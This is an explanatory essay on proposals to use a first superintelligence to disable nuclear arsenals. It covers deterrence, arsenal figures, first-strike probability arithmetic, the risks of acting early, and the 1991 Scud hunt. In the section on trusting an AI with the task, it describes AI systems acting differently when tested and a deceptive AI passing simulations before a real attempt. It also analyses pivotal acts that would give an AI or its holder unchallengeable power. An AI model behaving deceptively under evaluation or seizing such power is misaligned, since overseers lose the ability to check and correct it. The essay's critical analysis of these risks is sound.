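# Disabling nuclear arsenals with superintelligent AI: the proposal, its feasibility and the risks of acting early

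## Nuclear deterrence and what disarming an arsenal requires

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack, so nuclear-armed states have spent decades making their arsenals hard to find and hard to destroy. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose that the first state or group to control a sufficiently advanced AI should use it to neutralise nuclear weapons, either everyone's or a rival's. Judging that proposal requires understanding what it takes to disarm a nuclear state, with or without AI.

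A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, including weapons research. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, has published a stricter definition, under which the system surpasses humans in every cognitive field. An aligned AI reliably does what its legitimate operators intend. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. Nuclear arsenals are an obstacle to such an advantage because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is very dangerous to coerce, even if its other technology is far behind.

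### How deterrence works

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to prevent the opponent from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful strike could start and end a great-power war within hours, because the defender could no longer deter the attacker from using its remaining weapons.

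The protection against this is a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When each side has a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the other, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. Two states can be in this situation without having agreed to anything. In a crisis, it discourages leaders from striking first, because they expect ruin in return, and it allows leaders who fear an attack to wait, because their weapons would survive it. If one side begins to doubt that its forces would survive, it has less reason to wait and more reason to fire early, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier.

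A state can keep vulnerable missiles useful through launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so leaders must decide within minutes, using sensor data alone. A false alarm could then start the war that the policy is meant to prevent. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia keeps its strategic missiles, in silos and aboard submarines, ready to launch within minutes. Under its published 2024 doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory.

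China appears to be moving the same way. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, cites a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm it. The Chinese government still says it will never use nuclear weapons first.

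States also protect their weapons by spreading them over several kinds of launcher with different weaknesses, so an invention that defeated one kind would leave the others usable. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft whose location is known, but destroying it takes close to a direct hit. Silo missiles also react the fastest, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt. A mobile launcher is a large truck carrying a missile. It is easy to destroy but hard to find once it has left its garrison. A missile submarine is even harder to find, but it is also vulnerable once detected, and sending orders to it under water is difficult. Bombers are slow and exposed on the ground, but they can take off on warning of an attack and, unlike missiles, turn back.

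### The nine arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with some 9,745 in military stockpiles and the rest retired but still intact. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at around 70,300 warheads in 1986. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and the number available for use is rising.

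The table uses the SIPRI estimates. The split of Russian and Chinese missiles between silos and mobile launchers comes from the more detailed launcher tables in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| State | Stockpile | Deployed warheads | Land-based missile launchers | At sea | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
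| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324: 126 in silos, 198 mobile | 13 submarines, 208 missiles | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all in silos | 14 submarines, up to 280 missiles | 65 bombers, plus fighters in Europe |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 775: 343 in silos, 432 mobile | 6 submarines, 72 missiles | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 submarines, up to 64 missiles | 50 fighters |
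| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 submarines, up to 64 missiles | none |
| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 | 4 submarines, perhaps 3 operational | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 | none yet | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | none | 50 | 5 submarines, up to 20 cruise missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | about 60 | none | 150 or more, mostly of shorter range | none operational | none listed |

These totals can differ from the number of targets an attacker would have to find. The United Kingdom has four missile submarines, but normally only one is at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. About two of Russia's 13 missile submarines are in refit at any time. Of China's 432 mobile launchers, 300 carry the intermediate-range DF-26, and SIPRI assigns a nuclear role to only about a third of those; the rest have conventional warheads. An attacker unable to tell a nuclear DF-26 from a conventional one would have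 to hunt all 300. *Current status*, an independent count of Russia's forces for January 2026, also lists 180 mobile launchers for the Yars missile and 18 for the older Topol-M.

China's arsenal is the hardest to assess. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. The Pentagon expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and much of the growth is in silos. The paper's launcher table lists 320 silos for the DF-31B missile but only about 150 warheads for them, and the Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. *Is the Hunt Back On*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that this emphasis on silos leaves China more exposed to a disarming strike than a comparison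 of warhead numbers suggests. That seems right for fixed targets, although empty silos have some value as decoys because an attacker who cannot tell which are loaded must aim at every one.

Because Pakistan and Israel store their warheads separately from their launchers, an attacker that knew every storage site could in principle disarm either country on an ordinary day by reaching those sites, without tracking down any launchers. In a crisis, the warheads would move out of storage, and the number of targets would rise just as an attack became more likely.

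Warhead counts were more certain a few years ago. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to exchange data on their forces. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year, but the US government declined, and an assistant secretary of state called the treaty a "bad deal". As of May 2026, Russia had indicated that it would stay within the limits anyway.

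If Russia changed its mind, Kristensen and colleagues calculate that it could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading more warheads onto its existing launchers. Loading bombers would take hours or days, submarines months and land-based missiles several years. The United States could also add warheads, since each of its silo missiles now carries one and half of them could carry up to three. The extra warheads would make each launcher that survived an attack more destructive without giving the attacker more targets to hit. China was never a party to New START, and no comparable limit applies to it. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that all three powers were still upgrading their arsenals in the absence of new restraints, and urged them to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation.

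### The tasks of a disarming strike

A disarming first strike against an opponent with a full range of forces has to accomplish six things at nearly the same time.

1. Prevent launch on warning, either by arriving too fast for a decision or by keeping the warning from reaching the people who would act on it.
2. Destroy the silos, every one of which needs a very accurate hit.
3. Find the mobile launchers and keep track of them until the moment of attack.
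4. Find the submarines at sea, and keep track of them as well.
5. Cut command, so that leaders cannot send a launch order to the weapons that remain.
6. Intercept the missiles that the opponent does manage to fire.

Pimpale's list is much the same, but it has no separate entry for command and adds the nuclear taboo, leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. The taboo is more political than technical, but it was a real obstacle because planners expected even a perfect strike on silos to kill tens of millions of people through fallout.

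The list is shorter for some opponents. Britain has no silos or mobile launchers, so disarming it involves only its submarines, their orders and their missiles. Pakistan has no nuclear weapons at sea. Only Russia and China require all six tasks. China has more silos and mobile launchers to destroy, while Russia has more submarines to find and far more warheads already on its missiles.

Some of the tasks can make up for failures in others. If the attacker misses a few launchers, cutting their command links may prevent them from firing, and interceptors may stop any missiles they do launch. But the other tasks can't make up for poor timing, because the first silo to explode or submarine to disappear warns the defender, who may decide to use any remaining weapons at once.

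Russian doctrine allows for nuclear use even if an attacker tries to disable the weapons quietly, without explosions. Its conditions for nuclear use include actions against critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of the nuclear forces, and the text does not require those actions to be nuclear. A sabotage campaign that Russia discovered halfway through would meet this condition.

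### How complete the strike has to be

In most military operations, destroying 99 per cent of the targets is a triumph. The arithmetic of disarmament is less forgiving. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers, and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The chance that none survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the attacker has a 37 per cent chance of complete success and a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher gets through. For a 95 per cent chance that none of the 100 launchers survives, the chance of disabling each one must be the hundredth root of 0.95, or about 0.9995. This allows about one failure in 2,000 attempts.

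More launchers raise the standard further. The last column below repeats the calculation for Russia's 198 current mobile launchers, excluding its silos and submarines.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 198 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | below 0.01% | practically nil |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
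| 0.9995 | 0.05 | 95% | 91% |

The damage a surviving launcher could do depends on how many warheads it carries. A truck-mounted Yars launcher has one missile with an estimated three warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that Russia's newer submarines carry 16 missiles with four warheads each, so one that escaped could deliver 64. SIPRI's figures imply 80 to 100 warheads per American submarine. (Pimpale writes of hundreds, which is too high for present loadings.) An attacker might accept the risk of one surviving truck, particularly if it had interceptors, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting the risk of a surviving submarine.

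An attacker can compensate by aiming more than one weapon at each target. If each weapon succeeds nine times in ten and misses have unrelated causes, at least one of two weapons will succeed 99 times in 100, and at least one of four will succeed 9,999 times in 10,000. But misses can share a cause. If a launcher moved an hour ago, all four weapons aimed at its old location will miss.

The whole calculation has the same problem. It treats the attacks on individual launchers as independent, which would be fair if a hundred separate teams, each with its own methods, were hunting a hundred launchers. A real attack would probably rely on one sensor network to locate the targets and one body of software to interpret the data and assign the weapons, so a fault in either would make many strikes fail together. The defender can also try to cause such a fault. The Modern War Institute essay describes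 false imagery spliced into a satellite feed and malicious inputs to automated detection systems, and a deception of this kind that hides one launcher may well hide all of them.

In an extreme case, each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but every failure comes from a single shared fault that occurs one time in a hundred. All 100 launchers survive if the fault occurs, and otherwise none do. The expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying all the launchers rises from 37 to 99 per cent. The attacker also has a one per cent chance of facing the entire arsenal, whereas with independent failures the chance of six or more launchers surviving is below one in a thousand.

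Assuming that failures are independent can therefore make complete success look less likely than it is, and it obscures the possibility that nearly everything fails together. It also directs effort towards better weapons when the shared network may be what limits the strike. If that network has a 95 per cent chance of working on the day, and its failure would leave at least one launcher intact, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 per cent, however good the weapons are. If a strike depends on four such systems with unrelated faults, say one each for warning, land, sea and command, the maximum falls to about 81 per cent.

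An attacker would want to know these numbers before acting, but they are hard to learn. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that something fails no more than once in 2,000 attempts takes about 6,000 attempts without a failure. Tracking launchers and submarines could supply many attempts, but only under peacetime conditions. If the defender has held back a decoy or a change of routine for war, the attacker will first encounter it during the strike, at every target at once.

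The defender also faces the risk that its weapons share a weakness. A method that finds one submarine will probably find others of the same class, so a dozen submarines may protect a country little better than one. This is the strongest reason to maintain missile silos, trucks and submarines, at great expense, when any one of them would seem to be enough.

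## The proposal to disarm nuclear states with the first superintelligence

Proposals to use the first superintelligence against nuclear arsenals differ in whose weapons would be disabled and whether the owners would consent. In universal disarmament, whoever controls the superintelligence disables every arsenal, including their own country's. In one-sided disarmament, they disable their rivals' weapons and keep their own country's. In disarmament by agreement, the nuclear states give up their weapons under a treaty, and AI checks that they have complied. Hardly anyone has defended any of these as a detailed plan. Most writers ask whether one-sided disarmament would be possible, and they usually raise it to argue that a particular country should lead in AI.

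### Who has proposed what

The plainest statement of the proposal to disarm every nuclear state is one sentence on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. In a thread titled *Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, a participant proposed shrinking arsenals because a hostile AI could exploit weapons that are ready to launch. Someone replied with the suggestion that "the neutralisation of all nuclear weapons" be part of a pivotal act, but didn't say who would act or how. A pivotal act is a single action, taken with an early powerful AI, meant to permanently remove a catastrophic danger. The danger is usually other AI, and the standard example is using an AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

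Nuclear disarmament does not fit this idea well. People who think about pivotal acts generally look for the least capable AI that could do the job, because a weaker system is easier to align and test, and disarming nine states at once would probably take a very capable one. However, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another forum essay, warns that an early attempt to shut down rival AI projects could fail or escalate to nuclear war, especially if a government made it. A group planning such an attempt would therefore have reason to disable the arsenals first.

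*Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* (Macias, 2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a longer case for AI as a way out of nuclear danger. Macias expects a superhuman AI to govern better than people do, because it could predict more and would have no national interests of its own. He thinks countries that followed its advice would outperform the rest, and that wars would become less likely because the AI would settle the conflicts that lead to them. He does not propose disabling any weapons, so the essay is mainly useful as an argument for urgency, which supporters of any of the three versions could adopt.

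The best-known claim that one-sided disarmament is feasible comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a short lead in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks and 292 people.

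Aschenbrenner then claims that the advantage would probably be enough to "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent" through better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and missile defence. He says a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI improved very quickly. The Gulf War doesn't support a claim this strong, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post that shares many of Aschenbrenner's assumptions about AI, concludes that a large lead might make a disarming strike possible but would not give the attacker enough certainty to justify one.

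Aschenbrenner describes the ability to disarm nuclear states and the advantage it would bring, but he doesn't recommend an attack. He proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win the race. They would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, they would get a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in their affairs. He doesn't favour universal disarmament either, arguing that a world without nuclear weapons would be unstable.

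Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears the same capability in the hands of an autocracy, above all China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" under one government's control. He is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against such a government, because its AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy might also gain control of another country through surveillance and propaganda, without a nuclear response ever seeming appropriate.

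Amodei considers this possible but accepts that none of it may prove feasible, whereas Aschenbrenner considers it likely. Amodei urges nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their deterrents, though he adds that nobody knows which defences would work. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain predominance in AI so that it can contain autocracies, but he does not propose disarmament. Both writers conclude that democracies have to stay ahead. But officials in Beijing could use the same reasoning, with the names reversed, to justify a Chinese race for superintelligence.

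Disarmament by agreement gets the least attention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests in passing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. The paper does not propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Inspection by AI would also be a problem because a state would have to open its most secret sites to a system that it could not fully examine and that a rival might have built.

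*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers a related kind of verification with the opposite aim of preserving nuclear deterrents. A state would guarantee that its AI development will not undermine other states' deterrents, and inspectors would check its AI projects.

### The argument for acting

The case for using a superintelligence in this way starts from the observation that small risks accumulate. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, independently from year to year, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is

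1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent. Over a century it is 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. At 0.1 per cent a year the 50-year figure falls to about 5 per cent, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure directly.

History is a weak guide to the yearly risk of nuclear war. Macias describes each of the 77 years since Hiroshima as a miracle, but at a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of getting through all of them without a nuclear war is 46 per cent. The yearly risk would have to be around 4 per cent for that chance to fall to one in twenty. The record is evidence against a risk that high, but it does little to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

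Uncertainty about the yearly risk also somewhat lowers the chance of a war over many years. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, it still averages 1 per cent, but the chance of a war within 50 years is 33 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if the yearly risk is known to be 1 per cent.

The next premise is that politics has failed to remove the danger. Macias had hoped that trade, education and closer ties between national elites would gradually make great-power war pointless, but he gave up that hope after Xi Jinping concentrated power in China and Russia invaded Ukraine. The expiry of New START supports his pessimism. Yet politics has helped cut the world's stock of warheads by more than four-fifths since 1986. The argument needs only the weaker claim that politics is unlikely to remove the danger entirely, because a few hundred warheads are enough for a catastrophe.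 That claim seems right for the foreseeable future.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, the claim that an aligned superintelligence could disarm nuclear states. For universal or one-sided disarmament, the AI would have to do what its operators intend and reach every targeted weapon before the owners could respond. The danger would also have to not return, which depends on whether states could rebuild their arsenals. Disarmament by agreement would not require surprise, but every nuclear state would have to sign.

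### Acting now or waiting

Accumulating risk seems to favour speed, since each year of delay is another year in which a war could start. But delay also gives the group time to make the attempt safer. Suppose a group already controls a superintelligence that it believes to be aligned. If it acts now, the attempt causes a catastrophe with probability f0. If it spends a year on safety first, the probability falls to f1, but a nuclear war may start during that year, with probability r. A group that waits meets catastrophe either through the war or, if the year passes peacefully, through a failed attempt at the end of it. Waiting is therefore better when

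r + (1 − r)f1 < f0

To illustrate with invented numbers, let f0 be 20 per cent, f1 18 per cent and r 1 per cent. The left side is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.18, or about 18.8 per cent. That is below 20 per cent, so the group should wait.

A year later it faces the same choice. The table continues the example, assuming that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Years waited | Risk of the attempt by then | Chance that war comes first | Total chance of catastrophe |
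|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| 12 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

With these numbers, the best time to act is after eight years, and waiting 20 years is about as bad as acting immediately. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, works out the same trade-off for superintelligence in general and finds that waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly reduction in deployment risk exceeds the background risk. In its example, deployment risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent, so waiting stops being worthwhile once deployment risk reaches about 1 per cent. With a background risk of 1 per cent, as in the table, that threshold is about 9 per cent.

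For disarmament, the probability f0 has to cover every way the attempt could go wrong, including a perfectly aligned AI missing a submarine. The earlier example of 100 launchers gave a 63 per cent chance that at least one would survive. If one surviving launcher counts as a catastrophe, f0 is at least 63 per cent before the risk of misalignment is added. Better sensors and weapons could reduce that figure quickly, which is a further reason to wait.

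The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A nuclear war could kill much of humanity but leave survivors, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might leave none or take control permanently. If someone considers the war a tenth as bad as the AI catastrophe, the break-even point drops from about 9 per cent to just under 1 per cent. In the example, that would mean waiting about 29 years.

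Governments may reason differently, because they care most about their own survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that a government under nuclear threat would use a higher background risk than humanity as a whole should, and would therefore accept a more dangerous deployment. If it put its own risk at 5 per cent a year, it would break even at a deployment risk of about 34 per cent. The post concludes that safety research that reduced the deployment risk from, say, 50 to 30 per cent could increase the total risk to humanity, by making a reckless deployment attractive to a threatened government.

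Other writers have applied similar reasoning to the question of when to build superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

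Bostrom's result gives little support to an attempt at disarmament. He counts the interests of people alive today, and says in the forum version of the paper that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk. His imagined patients stand to gain from everything a superintelligence could do for them, whereas disarmament would remove only the nuclear part of their risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the general conclusion itself, and in *Full speed ahead* calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

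Both the formula and the table also rely on r staying the same whatever the group plans to do. This is the weakest assumption, because nuclear states would react to the plan.

### How other states would react to the plan

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. He was writing about AI companies that intend to use an advanced AI to shut down all other AI projects by force. Such a company needs staff who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and he expects them to become suspicious of outsiders and then of each other. Once they had the technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Departing employees would tell others about the plan, and competitors would race harder and take more risks, partly out of fear for their physical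 safety.

Critch also thinks the plan is unnecessary, because a company that develops alarming capabilities can demonstrate them to influential outsiders and help governments write rules. He accepts that humanity might want some means of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI developers to be the ones planning to build it.

Applying this to nuclear weapons is an analogy, and the danger is greater in the nuclear case because a frightened state can launch missiles, whereas a company might hurry its research or call a lawyer. Rendall and colleagues note that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes what a state might do if it expected a rival's AI to neutralise its arsenal. It could give more people the authority to launch, so that killing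 the president would not prevent retaliation. It could build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. All of these would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

A known intention to disarm others would therefore raise r, the yearly risk of war, and a higher r makes acting early look better. In the worked example, if the plan became known and r rose from 1 to 5 per cent, waiting a year would carry a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.18, or about 22 per cent, against 20 per cent for acting at once. The group would then have a reason to strike immediately, and its opponents could make the same calculation and expect a strike.

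A country that races to build superintelligence in order to end nuclear danger could increase that danger in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that faster AI development could undermine mutual assured destruction through autonomous weapons, better detection of nuclear forces and the use of AI in military decisions.

Critch's critics reply that he has no realistic alternative. One commenter on his essay wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and others doubted that evidence would persuade governments in time. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if nobody acts, control of AGI will spread to more and more people until one of them uses it to attack. It concludes that the first groups to have AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. The danger of AGI spreading is a better argument for restricting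 dangerous AI than for disarming nuclear states. Only nine countries hold nuclear weapons after eight decades, and the threat of retaliation gives each of them a strong reason not to strike another nuclear state first.

Keeping the intention secret would only partly reduce the risk of a preemptive attack, because a rival only has to believe that a large lead in AI would bring the capability, and prominent people in the field have already published that belief. Aschenbrenner himself expects states to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making such sabotage the basis of deterrence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go to war over a technology that many leaders still regard as science fiction, but they add that this could change if a rival's AI were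 visibly improving itself very fast.

Renouncing the plan in a way that other states could verify would reassure them somewhat, because states judge intentions as well as capabilities. This answers an objection that supporters of the proposal could raise, that renunciation gains nothing if the lead alone causes the fear. Handing the plan to someone more legitimate than a company, as Critch suggests for AI emergencies, would not help much. Russian leaders would be no calmer if disarming Russia were the policy of Washington or of an alliance. Disarmament by agreement avoids the problem because the states that own the weapons take part in it.

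### Trusting an AI with the task

An AI that could disarm nine nuclear states might be more dangerous than their arsenals. Macias disagrees, partly because astronomers have seen no sign of AI spreading through the galaxy. He argues that if AI regularly destroyed the civilisations that built it, it would survive them and spread, whereas nuclear war would leave nothing for astronomers to see. This is weak evidence, because astronomers would also see nothing if civilisations hardly ever arose.

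Rendall and colleagues consider AI the greater danger. They compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to gorillas trying to control people, and cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Power-seeking AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so the survey does not give a value for f0, but the result is hard to reconcile with a value near zero.

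Supporters can answer that the proposal assumes an aligned superintelligence, so the danger of a misaligned one is a reason not to build it but doesn't affect how to use it once it exists. That is a fair answer for a group that already has the system and good grounds for trusting it, but not for anyone who offers nuclear disarmament as a reason to build superintelligence sooner, as Macias in effect does. If the nuclear risk is 1 per cent a year, the risk over ten years is a little under 10 per cent. Someone who thought AI far more dangerous than that would accept ten more years of nuclear risk to allow ten more years of alignment research.

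Even a group that already had the system could not test its alignment on the real task. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. An AI would gain nothing from a simulated disarmament, but a real one would leave it, or whoever directed it, in a position that nobody could easily challenge. Both an aligned system and a deceptive one waiting for the real attempt would do well in the simulation, so the group could not use even a perfect score to tell which it had.

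The group could reduce its dependence on the AI by giving it only parts of the work, such as analysing sensor data or designing equipment, and having people build and operate the result. A commenter on Critch's essay recommends a similar approach to dangerous AI in general, which is to use the weakest system that can do the job and remove any abilities it does not need. People could then check each part of the AI's work. But involving more people and taking more time would make a leak more likely, and a disarming strike depends on surprise. Disarmament by agreement again has the advantage, since human inspectors could catch an AI inspector's mistakes before any state had given up all its weapons.

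Nuclear weapons also add to the danger from AI. In *Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, the participant who wanted smaller arsenals worried that a hostile AI could manipulate forces ready for launch. Neutralising the arsenals would remove that risk, but lowering their alert levels would remove much of it without giving any AI access to them.

### Coercion, war and rearmament afterwards

If one state disarmed all the others, it would be the only nuclear power. Goldstein and Salib write that it could "dictate terms to the rest of the world", demand tribute or annex large territories. They are unsure that AGI could disable nuclear arsenals, because the weapons are simple machines that do not depend on computer networks, but they consider the consequences dire whichever state wins. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though the American arsenal was small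 then.

Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that it matters who holds the monopoly. He prefers a coalition of democracies because they are better at correcting their mistakes, and he wants it to promise not to interfere in other countries. The promise would be hard to enforce because those countries would have nothing left to threaten the coalition with. Amodei, who also wants democracies to lead, worries that AI would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and that democratic governments could turn such weapons on their own citizens.

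The most restrained group also might not be the first to act. In the discussion under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the author argues that ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction while selfish ones would not. According to an exchange under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a government that cares about its population needs near-certainty before it strikes, while one that is willing to lose cities can act with a much smaller lead.

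Universal disarmament would leave the monopoly in place, though it looks fairer than one-sided disarmament. The holder would give up its warheads but keep the superintelligence that had defeated every other nuclear state. It could then rearm before anyone else or develop new weapons that nobody could match. For the other states, the difference between the two kinds of disarmament might depend entirely on the holder's good behaviour.

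Major conventional wars might also return. Goldstein and Salib credit nuclear deterrence with preventing total war between the superpowers, and they warn that disarmament would remove this incentive for peace. If they are right, r overstates the gain from disarmament, because a risk of conventional war would replace part of the nuclear risk. A defender of disarmament could reply that even a conventional war on the scale of the Second World War is survivable, while a full nuclear exchange may not be. The holder of the superintelligence could also forbid such wars and enforce the ban. This second reply is plausible, but it assumes that the holder would effectively govern the world.

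The comparison with past wars may also be too optimistic. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce new weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons and tiny drones that kill people one at a time, so there could still be several ways to kill most of the world's population even without nuclear weapons.

Finally, states could rebuild their arsenals. Nuclear weapons are simple, which makes them hard to disable from a distance and also fairly easy to make again for a country with the materials and engineers. Aschenbrenner argues that a few weapons would matter far more after complete disarmament than they did under the arms control agreements of the 1980s. Those agreements left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building some more. In a world with none, the first country to build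 a handful would threaten everyone else. Countries would therefore be most tempted to cheat, and most afraid that others were cheating, once disarmament was complete.

Keeping states disarmed would therefore require someone to monitor uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors and old stocks of plutonium for as long as anyone knew how to make a bomb, and to stop any state that tried to build one. A superintelligence might do this well, perhaps with less intrusion than human inspectors. But the pivotal act would then be only the start of a permanent monitoring system, and its operators would have to remain trustworthy through every change of government. Disarmament by agreement would need the same system, but the inspected states would have a say in who ran it.

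## Finding mobile missiles on land

The best-documented hunt for mobile missiles took place in Iraq in 1991. Early in the Gulf War, Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks. The missiles carried conventional warheads and were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but the American-led coalition feared that Israel would retaliate and that its own Arab members would then leave. The coalition controlled Iraq's airspace and searched for the launchers for about six weeks, but it could never prove that its aircraft had destroyed any of them.

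### The Scud hunt

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties in the anti-Scud effort. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the U.S. Air Force's official study of the air campaign, explains that such totals mislead because they include support flights and about 1,000 patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else. The survey counts about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or possible hiding places such as road bridges, and about 30 per cent hit factories and other support facilities. Only about 215 were aimed at mobile launchers.

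Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, more than twice as many as Iraq probably had. According to Time, American commanders announced that 16 had been destroyed, while Iraq said it had lost none. At least 19 launchers survived the war. The survey says a handful may have been destroyed, but found no "indisputable proof" that aircraft working alone destroyed any. In late January American officers showed journalists a video of an air strike as evidence that they had hit at least three launchers, but the vehicles were probably fuel trucks.

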